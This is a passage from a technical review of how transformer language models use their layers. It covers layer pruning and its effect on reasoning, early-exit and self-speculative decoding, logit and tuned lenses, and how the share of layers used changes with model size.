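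Pruning also commonly makes models' text repetitive, but that doesn't explain these failures. Qwen and Llama still produced largely fluent text after deletions around the layers whose loss most hurt their mathematics and coding. Deleting Mistral's layer 24 made the model ramble on after giving a valid answer but did not lower its scores.

Removing layers harms long reasoning even more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, on 30 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. An answer can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, and both models normally do better when they can use more tokens. After losing two or three layers, Qwen3-8B scored far lower and gained little from extra tokens. s1.1-7B benefited substantially less from extra tokens after losing just one layer. Qwen3-8B's MMLU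 score, by contrast, declined only gradually as more layers were removed.

Removing layers can make a model repeat itself. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same passage at least ten times. When they removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence from Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% with one layer gone and to 100% with two. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes a related problem in which models with individual weights removed can reach the right answer and then loop without committing to it.

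In experiments by Wang and colleagues, finetuning a pruned model on worked solutions almost eliminated its verbatim loops but did not restore its reasoning. The pruned model fell further behind the intact one as both got more reasoning tokens.

### Selecting an answer is easier than producing it

Multiple-choice tests show the model the correct answer among the options. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can hide. They removed half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B but kept all its layers, so the results apply to layer removal only by analogy. Each question came with a passage to answer it from, so the test measured reading rather than recall of stored facts.

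They tested the model on 200 questions per language, each in two ways. In one, the model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable next token. In the other, they compared the probabilities it gave to four possible answers. They kept only the questions that the intact model got right both ways. Then they pruned the model and counted how often it still ranked the right answer first but no longer wrote it.

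This happened for 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Across all nine languages the rate was about 28%. Two other models had higher rates, 39% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

In most of these cases the right answer was still close to the top of the model's predictions, and its first token had a median rank of 3.5. On a subset of the questions, pruning lowered the accuracy of written answers from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when the model could try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

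The automatic scoring probably exaggerates the loss a little. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but consistent with the first, and the scoring counted it as an error.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, pruning hurt written answers clearly more than multiple-choice scores only at 8B and 14B. The smaller models also became worse at selecting answers. If the same is true of layer removal, multiple-choice tests would miss more of the damage in larger models, and some of those models' apparent robustness on MMLU would come from the test. Phi-3-mini doesn't fit a general rule about size, because it has a large gap between written and multiple-choice performance despite being smaller than Qwen3-8B.

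The form of the test also affects which layers seem important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted each layer in turn from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the options, most of the harm came from deleting the earliest layers. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and later layers also lowered scores substantially. Both tests required the same knowledge, so the extra damage probably reflects trouble producing an answer.

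### Larger models also lose reasoning

Most tests of reasoning after layer removal have used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from the Llama-2 70B results, the main evidence on larger models comes from *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (Song and Zheng, 2026), which studied mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, without retraining. Song and Zheng let each model try every mathematics problem 2,048 times and every coding problem 512 times, to distinguish problems that a pruned model cannot solve from those it solves less often.

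Even with so many attempts, the models solved far fewer problems after half their layers were removed. Averaged over four mathematics and coding tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 9.4% as many problems as before, and GLM-4.7-Flash solved 5.4% as many. With 30% of its layers removed, the Qwen model solved three of 30 AIME problems at least once, while the intact model solved 29. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of these three successes may be lucky guesses.

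Removing half of the experts, the alternative feed-forward blocks within each layer, shrank the Qwen model almost as much as removing half of its layers, to 18.5 billion parameters rather than 17.8 billion. Unlike the model with fewer layers, however, the model with fewer experts still solved about as many problems as the original. One reason is that each token still passed through the same number of experts in every layer, so the computation per token hardly changed. Removing layers cut the parameters used for each token from 2.95 to 1.73 billion. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but it shows that a model can have redundant stored parameters even when it needs its layers.

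### Is knowledge shallow and reasoning deep?

Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers are probably critical for storing and retrieving knowledge, while deeper ones are important for computations such as mathematical reasoning. Song and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, but their results only partly support it. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the deletions that hurt GSM8K performance most included layers 6, 23 and 35. Layer 6 is early, and layer 35 is the final layer, which may matter mainly for turning hidden states into output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful deletions were in the early and middle layers.

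Shrestha and colleagues also found differences between families. Arithmetic failed most often after middle layers were deleted from Llama, but after later layers were deleted from Qwen2.5-7B, even though the models are nearly the same size. The claim that reasoning depends on deep layers therefore fits Qwen2.5 better than Llama.

The argument that models store knowledge in their early layers has a different weakness, which is that deleting the first few layers harms almost every task, including GSM8K math problems in Llama. Later layers may need the early ones to process the input first, for example by joining pieces of words into units. A model without those early layers would then fail a knowledge test wherever it stored the knowledge.

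Results on HellaSwag conflict. Llama-2 70B scored worse after any pruning, but Song and colleagues could delete any single middle or late layer of Llama-3.1-8B with almost no drop in score. The two experiments used different models and removed different numbers of layers, and either difference could explain the conflict.

Written reasoning may also fail first because it takes many steps. Suppose that deleting a layer lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. The loss is small on a one-step question, but on a 20-step problem the chance of success falls from 82% to 36% if the errors are independent and the model never corrects them. Long reasoning would look especially dependent on the deleted layer even if that layer contributed equally to every task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the one-token arithmetic test also showed damage, but it could account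 for much of the gap between MMLU and AIME.

Wang and colleagues found that deleting almost any single layer from s1.1-7B reduced its AIME performance, which suggests that long reasoning uses the whole network. The test had only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points and small differences between layers are unreliable.

Which layers look redundant also depends on which other layers the experimenter removes and how they repair the model. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into groups, mostly of two, and tested removing every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. Except for a few critical groups, usually near the start of the model, removing two nearby groups together did more harm than the sum of the harm from removing each alone.

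When at least four groups of layers were removed, the best choice was always two or three separate runs of layers. Removing the best single run instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. Each pruned model was then repaired, without further training, by fitting a matrix to replace each missing run. After this repair, a single run was the best choice or close to it. Which layers looked most expendable therefore depended on whether the model was repaired, even with the same original model and measure of harm.

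Deleting a layer shows whether a model needs it for a task under particular conditions, not whether the skill resides there. Suppose one layer moves the digits of a sum to the final token, a second adds them and a third turns the result into an output token. Deleting any of the three would ruin the arithmetic, though only the second does the adding. If two layers held copies of the same fact, deleting either one alone would do no harm, so neither would appear to store it. Finding where a model recalls a fact therefore takes more targeted interventions, such as activation patching.

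## How early in the network is the next token settled?

Pruning removes the same layers for every token, but some tokens are much easier to predict than others. After "The capital of France is", a model has to recall a fact, while after "on the other" it can complete a stock phrase. If a 32-layer model's prediction is settled by layer 20, the last 12 layers may be unnecessary for that token, even if other tokens need them. Early exit tries to skip such layers by stopping at an intermediate layer and using its prediction.

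### How early exit works

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential version called CALM. After each layer, the model turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities and computes a confidence score. It stops at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold. One of the paper's three scores is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. If layer 5 gives "Paris" 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.3, the gap is 0.2 and the model continues. If layer 6 gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and the model outputs "Paris". The other two scores are the similarity between successive hidden states and the output of a small trained classifier.

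Stopping early causes a problem for later tokens, because each attention block computes vectors called keys and values from the hidden states of earlier tokens. A token that stopped at layer 6 has no hidden states from later layers. CALM copies its layer-6 state to the skipped layers, and each of them computes its own keys and values from the copy. When Schuster and colleagues copied the keys and values themselves instead, a quality score for news summaries fell from about 38 to 23.

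Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, an idealised rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final one. It used an average of 1.5 of 8 layers per token on the summaries, with almost no loss of quality. Practical rules based on confidence made generation up to about three times as fast. But the model had two advantages that most current language models lack. It was a T5, so a separate encoder processed the whole article before those 8 layers generated the summary, and it had been trained to predict the next token from every layer.

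The saving depends on how many tokens stop early and on where they stop. If a share p of tokens exits at layer e of L, the share of layer computations saved is

saving = p × (1 − e/L)

If 40% of tokens exit at layer 16 of 32, the saving in computation is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If 90% exit but only at layer 30, it is less than 6%. The real saving is smaller, because the confidence checks take time and the skipped layers still have to compute keys and values.

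*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) reports a similar calculation for an ordinary model, Llama-1 7B, as it completed one programming problem. On average, the token the model produced first became its top choice after 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about 27% of the layers. The word "for" at the start of a loop became the top choice only at the last layer, though it looks easy to predict. The word "range" was the top choice by layer 7, lost its place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. One prompt is too few for a reliable average, but it shows that a prediction can change in the late layers.

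### Letting the full model check the early guesses

One wrong token can send the rest of a text in the wrong direction. Self-speculative decoding avoids this by using early exit only for a draft, which the full model then checks. The version by Elhoushi and colleagues works in three steps:

1. Run only the first few layers, say 8 of 32, and write a draft of several tokens one after another.
2. Run the remaining 24 layers on all the draft tokens at once, reusing the stored results of the first 8.
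3. Keep the draft up to the first token where the full model disagrees, insert the full model's token there, and start again.

If the draft is "Paris, which lies on the Thames" and the full model would generate "Seine" instead of "Thames", the method keeps everything before "Thames" and continues from "Seine". The final text is the same as what the full model would have generated on its own. The method saves time because a GPU can check a dozen tokens together much faster than it can generate them one by one.

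Elhoushi and colleagues trained their models further so that the early layers would draft better. During this training they skipped layers at random, later ones more often, and penalised wrong predictions at intermediate layers as well as the last. Llama-2 7B then drafted news summaries from layer 8. The full model accepted 69% of the draft tokens, and generation ran 1.86 times as fast. When the model wrote whole summaries from layer 8 without the full model checking them, its score for overlap with reference summaries was 0.012, compared with 0.079 for the original model. An early layer can therefore predict most single tokens correctly and still be unable to write a usable text.

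Drafting also works without extra training. *SWIFT* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) skips selected middle layers of Llama-2 and Code Llama models during drafting, making generation 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The best layers to skip depend on the task. A selection tuned for storytelling made that task 1.47 times as fast, but mathematical reasoning only 1.01 times as fast. *ConfLayers* (Amer, Das and Kurdahi, 2026) uses confidence to choose which layers to skip and reports speedups of up to 1.4 times.

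These speedups don't show that the skipped layers are unnecessary, because every token in the final text still passes through all the layers during the check. The time saved comes from checking many tokens in parallel.

### An early layer can hold an answer that the output matrix cannot read

Early exit without extra training applies the model's output matrix to intermediate layers, as the logit lens does, but that matrix was trained only on the last layer's output. Suppose hidden states had just two values, and the output matrix computed the score for "Paris" from the first value alone. If layer 10 stored the answer in the second value, as (0, 5), the logit lens would give "Paris" a score of 0, even though a later layer could move the 5 to the first position.

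*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* documents several such failures. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, rather than a plausible next one. The logit lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. The final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

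The tuned lens corrects for this by transforming the hidden state before reading it:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ moves features from the directions that layer l uses to the ones the output matrix uses. In the two-value example, it would swap the values, turning (0, 5) into (5, 0). The vector bₗ approximates what the remaining layers add on average. Researchers train a separate Aₗ and bₗ for each layer to make the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model. The lens's predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's in every model family tested, including models of up to 20 billion parameters.

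Like any probe, a trained lens might pick up information that the model does not use. In tests, deleting the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This makes the lens more credible, but it doesn't show that the model has settled on the lens's prediction. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out about the logit lens.

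### The earliest guesses are mostly common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to record the top-ranked next token at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia, they accounted for more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. By the final layer, Pythia had replaced about 80% of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly all of those outside the 100 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the models eventually replace roughly 60% to 80% of the guesses made across the early layers.

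The common words predicted in early layers might come from the lens rather than the model. A lens trained to imitate the final output could learn on its own to predict frequent tokens, because they are the best guess when there is no information about the text. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens with the token "the" weighted a thousand times less than usual. "The" was still the second most common prediction in early layers, which makes a simple training bias a less likely explanation. The logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in early layers, but so would a lens that produced noise, because rare tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary.

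When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32, on average, in both Pythia and Llama-3. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. Part of this difference arises because an early layer that nearly always ranks "the" first will be right whenever the answer is "the". Position within an answer also mattered. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token answer such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because each token makes the next one easier to predict.

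On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the valid options rising to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and the model choosing between them later. Gupta and colleagues checked this with activation patching, which does not depend on a lens. They took a hidden state from a question whose answer was "positive" or "negative" and copied it into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one.

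In three of the models, the tuned lens placed this change at about the same layer as patching did. In Llama-3 8B it placed the change too late, because near misses such as lower-case letters and the word "neutral" took up top ranks. So even a trained lens can give the wrong layer for a change.

### "Settled" can mean three things

A token becomes decodable when a lens or probe can find it in the hidden state, even if other tokens rank higher. It becomes the top choice when it has the highest probability. It reaches its final probability when the remaining layers no longer change that probability much. These invented readings for "The capital of France is" show how far apart the three events can be:

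| Layer (of 32) | Probability of "Paris" | Top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | "the" |
| 18 | 0.30 | "Paris" |
| 22 | 0.25 | "a" |
| 25 | 0.50 | "Paris" |
| 32 | 0.90 | "Paris" |

"Paris" can be decoded by layer 12, becomes the top choice at layer 18, and stays the top choice from layer 25 onward. If the model always outputs its most probable token, stopping at layer 25 doesn't change the result. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it would produce "Paris" only half the time using layer 25's probabilities, but 90% of the time using layer 32's.

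Published measures of settling differ in the same way. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, treat a token as settled at the first layer whose full set of probabilities comes within a fixed distance of the final layer's. They applied this measure to reasoning models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled fairly early, while the answer and the tokens after "+" and "=" settled late.

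Under their rule, a token counts as settled even if its prediction later moves away again. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes such tokens by requiring the probabilities to stay close at every later layer. With a strict enough threshold, almost no token settles early. *TIDE* (2026), which describes an early-exit system, checked for convergence at several layers with a threshold of 0.98. Every token converged only at the last check, at layer 35 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and layer 11 of 12 in the much older GPT-2.

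### Do newer and larger models settle later?

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how many layers current models could skip without extra training. Its oracle runs the full model, compares each layer's logits with the final ones, and exits at the first layer where the cosine similarity reaches a threshold. For each model and test, the researchers chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. The score in the last column of the table, from 0 to 1, is meant to measure how well a model suits early exit.

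| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.3% | 4.5% | 0.59 |

Even the best result, 7.3%, is small. Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, but the bound applies only to exit rules based on logit similarity. The top token settles earlier than the logits, so an oracle that stopped as soon as the top token matched the final one could save more without changing the text. For Llama-1 7B, such a rule would have saved about 27% on the one prompt that Elhoushi and colleagues examined.

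Wei and colleagues report that newer generations of models are less suited to early exit. Llama fits this pattern, with its early-exit score falling from 0.52 for Llama-2 7B to 0.46 for Llama-3 8B. But Qwen's score rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.51 for Qwen3 8B. GPT-OSS 20B, released in 2025, has the highest score of all.

The score is also a poor guide to the actual saving. Llama-2 7B and Qwen3 8B score almost the same, but Llama-2 could skip far more layers. For each layer l of L, the score combines the similarity Sₗ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of layers skipped:

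Aₗ = Sₗ^α × (1 − l/L)^(1−α)

It then averages Aₗ over the layers. If the two factors have equal weight (α = 0.5) and a cosine of zero becomes 0.5 after rescaling, a 32-layer model whose intermediate logits had no similarity to the final ones would score about 0.47, roughly the same as Llama-3 8B.

The evidence that longer training makes intermediate layers harder to read is stronger, because it comes from models of fixed size. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more data, perplexity fell at the last layer but rose sharply at the middle one. Wei and colleagues found that the outputs of Pythia 12B's middle layers became less like the final output as training went on. Instruction tuning had the same effect on Qwen3 4B. When layer 16 is read directly through the output matrix, its perplexity on Wikipedia is 1,900 in Llama-2 7B and 110,000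 in Llama-3 8B, which is about as bad as choosing at random from Llama-3's whole vocabulary. Longer training may explain part of this difference, since Meta trained Llama-3 on far more text.

All these measurements share the weakness of the logit lens. Llama-3's middle layers might contain as much information about the next token as Llama-2's, but in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. After the extra training for early exit, the perplexity at layer 16 of Llama-3 8B fell to 12, but that training changed the layers, so we can't tell from this result what they held before. Comparing the two models with a tuned lens would be a better test. Gupta and colleagues included both models but did not measure how much computation each could save.

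The evidence on size is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that the score usually rose with size within the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Llama-4 families. In experiments by Elhoushi and colleagues, whether the larger model gained more speed depended on the training. The Llama-2 7B gained more than the 13B on all three tasks when both were trained further, with speedups of 1.54 times and 1.34 times on one set of summaries, for example. Among models trained from scratch, a 7B gained more than a 1.5B, with speedups of 2.16 times and 1.76 times.

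Both models trained from scratch drafted tokens from layer 8, and the full model accepted about 78% of them in the 7B and 77% in the 1.5B. Layer 8 is a third of the way through the 24-layer 1.5B model and a quarter of the way through the 32-layer 7B, so the larger model needed a smaller share of its depth to draft about as well. Both models had seen only 26 billion tokens and had learned to predict from early layers, so ordinary models may behave differently.

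Larger models can also lose more quality when tokens skip layers. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) tested T5 models on summarising conversations, using an oracle whose early predictions always matched the final ones. Only the hidden states copied for the skipped layers could therefore reduce quality, and they lowered the score by 0.67 points in T5-small and 1.24 in T5-large.

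Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit remains promising for dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers) above 20 billion parameters. Their score supports this, but they did not measure the saving directly at that size. The largest dense models in their oracle test, Llama-3 and Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters, could each skip less than 1% of their layers.

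## Do larger models use a larger share of their layers?

In many models, the second half of the layers does much less than the first to compute results that later layers build on or that attention carries to later tokens. The second half can still change the prediction for the current token. An early-exit rule based on logits, which checks only for such changes, can skip less than 1% of the layers in Llama-3 8B. This suggests that the model uses nearly its full depth to predict the current token.

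In most measurements, the number of layers that build new results grows roughly in proportion to the model's total number of layers, so larger models don't use a larger share of their layers this way. The exact share depends heavily on how it is measured. In one experiment that added layers without making the model wider, the share of useful layers fell.

### Llama 3.1 70B changes near its middle

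Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using problems from GSM8K, the grade-school math test. For each layer they measured the relative size of its update:

relative size = ‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for the attention blocks. It rose again only in the last few layers.

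Some decline in the relative size of each layer's update would be normal, because the stream grows as layers add to it. Suppose every layer added a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. After n layers the stream would have a length of about √n, so the relative size of an update would be about 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. This decline is gradual, so the stream's growth alone doesn't explain a sharp change at the middle.

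The cosine similarity between the update and the residual stream changed in the same place. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle. The paper's rough interpretation is that the model stops erasing features about halfway through and starts strengthening existing ones.

### Late layers affect the current token but hardly any later ones

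Neither measure shows whether later layers depend on what a layer adds. To find out, Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer s and measured the relative change in the update of every later layer l:

change(s, l) = ‖(hₗ − hₗ₋₁) − (h̄ₗ − h̄ₗ₋₁)‖ / ‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖

Here h is a hidden state from the normal run, and h̄ is the matching state from the run without layer s. They recorded the largest value over all tokens and prompts rather than the average, because a model might need some layers only rarely.

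Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them, even on the token where the effect was greatest. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output probabilities.

These two results are consistent if the late layers work mostly independently of one another. Suppose the score for the right token is 10 after layer 60, and layers 61, 62 and 63 add 3, 2 and 1, each responding to what was already in the residual stream at layer 60. Removing layer 61 lowers the final score from 16 to 13, but layers 62 and 63 still add 2 and 1.

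Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. The logit lens's predictions also began to converge on the model's final predictions around the middle. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token and computes little that the model reuses.

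The transformer's design accounts for part of this. Layer 60's output for one token can affect later tokens only through the attention blocks of layers 61 to 80, whereas layer 10's output can affect them through 70 layers. The last layer has no attention blocks after it, so its effect on later tokens must be zero in any transformer. But the number of remaining layers shrinks gradually with depth, whereas the measured effect dropped off around the middle of the model.

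Using a more local test, Csordás and colleagues found that some layers build directly on others. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread to other layers. Most pairs of layers showed little effect, but a few showed a strong one, and these were not always neighbours. Some of the strong pairs probably belong to known mechanisms such as induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

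The main results come from 10 randomly chosen GSM8K problems. That may be enough to show how the model usually processes this kind of text, because each problem has many tokens and the change at the middle is large. But ten problems are too few to rule out rare deep computations, since taking the largest effect can reveal one only if at least one of the problems triggers it.

### The same pattern at other sizes, with one exception

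Llama 3.1 8B and 405B also show a sharp drop in relative update size near the middle, which is around layer 16 of 32 in the smaller model and layer 63 of 126 in the larger. If the larger model used its 94 extra layers mainly to build new results, the drop should come at a much larger fraction of its depth. Csordás and colleagues identify the drop in plots and don't give its exact position, so they could have missed a shift of a few percentage points of depth between sizes.

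Instruction tuning made little difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, every layer seemed to matter slightly more for later tokens, but the contrast between the two halves of the model remained. The conference version of the paper by Csordás and colleagues adds OLMo 2, another open model family, and reaches the same overall conclusions.

Qwen 3 fits this pattern less well. In the 8B and 14B models, the relative size of the later layers' updates fell less than in Llama, especially in the 14B. The 32B model differed from every other model tested and appeared to use all its layers, though the early ones contributed less than the late ones. Up to about layer 40 of 64, its layers made little use of one another's results from earlier tokens. A single layer then seemed to collect most of those results and pass them on.

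Qwen 3 32B's apparent greater use of its depth is more likely due to something specific to how Alibaba built or trained it than to its size. It is the largest Qwen 3 model in the study, but Llama 3.1 70B and 405B are larger and show the usual pattern. Even in Qwen 3 32B, the late layers had a reduced effect on later tokens.

### Layers at the same relative depth resemble one another

A transition that always falls near the middle doesn't show that small and large models compute the same things before and after it. Csordás and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states of two models directly. They chose Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, with 48, which split text into the same tokens. For every pair of layers they trained a linear map, a matrix that turns the small model's hidden state into a prediction of the large model's. That required more than 1,300 maps and 80 GPU-days.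 The error of each map f was

error = ‖h(14B, layer l) − f(h(1.5B, layer m))‖ / ‖h(14B, layer l)‖

Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the 14B model, so layer 14 of 28 corresponded to about layer 24 of 48. If the 14B model did the small model's work in its first 28 layers and something new in the other 20, layer 14 of the small model would best predict layer 14 of the 14B model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the 14B model is more likely a stretched version of the small one.

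That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment, which shows which layers match best, because even the best match can leave a large error. The small model's hidden states have 1,536 values and the 14B model's have 5,120, so a linear map from the small model can reproduce variation in at most 1,536 of those 5,120 dimensions. If the 14B model computed new features alongside the old ones, they could be in the part that the map misses, and the best matches would still lie at equal relative depth. The experiment is good evidence against new computation being added in layers after the old, but weaker evidence against it being spread throughout the network.

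It also covers only one pair of models, but Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found a similar pattern in 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model. For each text at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states. To compare two layers, they counted how many texts appeared on both layers' lists for the same text. Two random lists would share about 0.05 texts on average.

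For one text about ice climbing, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten entries. The lists from Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six, while those from Llama's own layers 10 and 30 shared none. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths had more similar lists than other layers did, and the difference was statistically significant.

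Corresponding layers are not always at the same relative depth. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so in this example a relative depth of 0.31 in Llama corresponds to 0.48 in Gemma, while 0.94 corresponds to 0.95. Wolfram and Schein describe the shared sequence as stretched and squeezed to fit different models. Their method also depends on whatever dominates the hidden states, which can be superficial. Many of the texts listed for both models at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

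### Effective depth in Qwen2.5

Hu and colleagues put numbers on the transition in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth in three ways:

- **Cosine:** the layer where the cosine turns from negative to positive, averaged over whole layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks.
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
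- **Top-5 overlap:** the first layer where the lens's five most probable tokens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

They number the layers from 0, so the effective depth ratio is

ratio = (effective depth + 1) / number of layers

In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the cosine changes sign at layer 43 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses a plausible ending. The model has 64 layers, so the ratio is (43 + 1)/64 = 0.69. The table gives the HellaSwag results for the four instruction-tuned models. The numbers in brackets are the number of layers up to and including the effective depth.

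| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 (17) | 0.79 (22) | 0.86 (24) |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 (18) | 0.93 (26) | 0.96 (27) |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 (28) | 0.85 (41) | 0.96 (46) |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 (44) | 0.95 (61) | 0.97 (62) |

The instruction-tuned models are the best ones for comparing sizes. The base models that Hu and colleagues used at 1.5B and 7B are specialised in mathematics, while those at 14B and 32B are general models, so any trend among them would combine the effects of size and training.

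Hu and colleagues call the cosine ratio remarkably stable, which is roughly fair. From the 1.5B to the 32B model, the total number of layers grows by a factor of 2.3 and the number of effective layers by a factor of 2.6. If the 32B model had only 17 effective layers, as the 1.5B model does, its ratio would have been 0.27.

The ratio does vary somewhat between models. On HellaSwag it ranges from 0.58 to 0.69, and the largest model has the highest value. On GSM8K the four models have ratios of 0.75, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.73, and on the harder AIME problems 0.71, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.69, so the largest model doesn't consistently have the highest ratio. The 7B model's ratio alone varies from 0.64 to 0.75 between datasets, which is as wide as the range across model sizes on HellaSwag. With that much variation, four models are enough to rule out a large trend with size, but not a modest one in either direction.

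Measured by top-5 overlap, the ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.97, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge a mild upward trend in the lens measures. But nearly all of the ratio's rise occurs between the 1.5B and 7B models, which both have 28 layers, so added depth can't have caused it. From 7B to 32B, the number of layers more than doubles, but the ratio rises only from 0.96 to 0.97.

Even a steady rise in this ratio could occur simply because a fixed number of final layers is a smaller share of a deeper model. In the three larger models, only one or two layers remain after the effective depth. If every model used its last two layers to turn the hidden state into output tokens, the ratio would be 0.93 with 28 layers and 0.97 with 64.

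The estimated share of layers a model uses depends more on the choice of measure than on the model's size. In the 14B model, building ends after 28 layers according to the cosine and after 46 according to top-5 overlap, so the model would be using either 58% or 96% of its depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap started to rise at about the point where the cosine changed sign. If Qwen2.5 behaves similarly, much of the gap comes from marking the end of building where the overlap exceeds 0.3 instead of where it starts to rise.

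A threshold can fail badly as a measure. For a 1.5B Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the reported KL ratio on GSM8K was 0.07, or two layers of 28, while top-5 overlap gave 0.86. A brief dip in the divergence near the start of the network would be enough to trigger the threshold, so the 0.07 is much more likely to be an artifact of the measure than a sign that the model does its work in two layers.

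Results that don't depend on a threshold give some support to the claim that the share of layers used stays stable. Hu and colleagues repeated the skipping experiment at each model size and found that the influence of skipped layers faded similarly. They also replaced single tokens' hidden states with an uninformative average to find the last layer at which the model still needed the original. That layer stayed at about the same relative depth across sizes.

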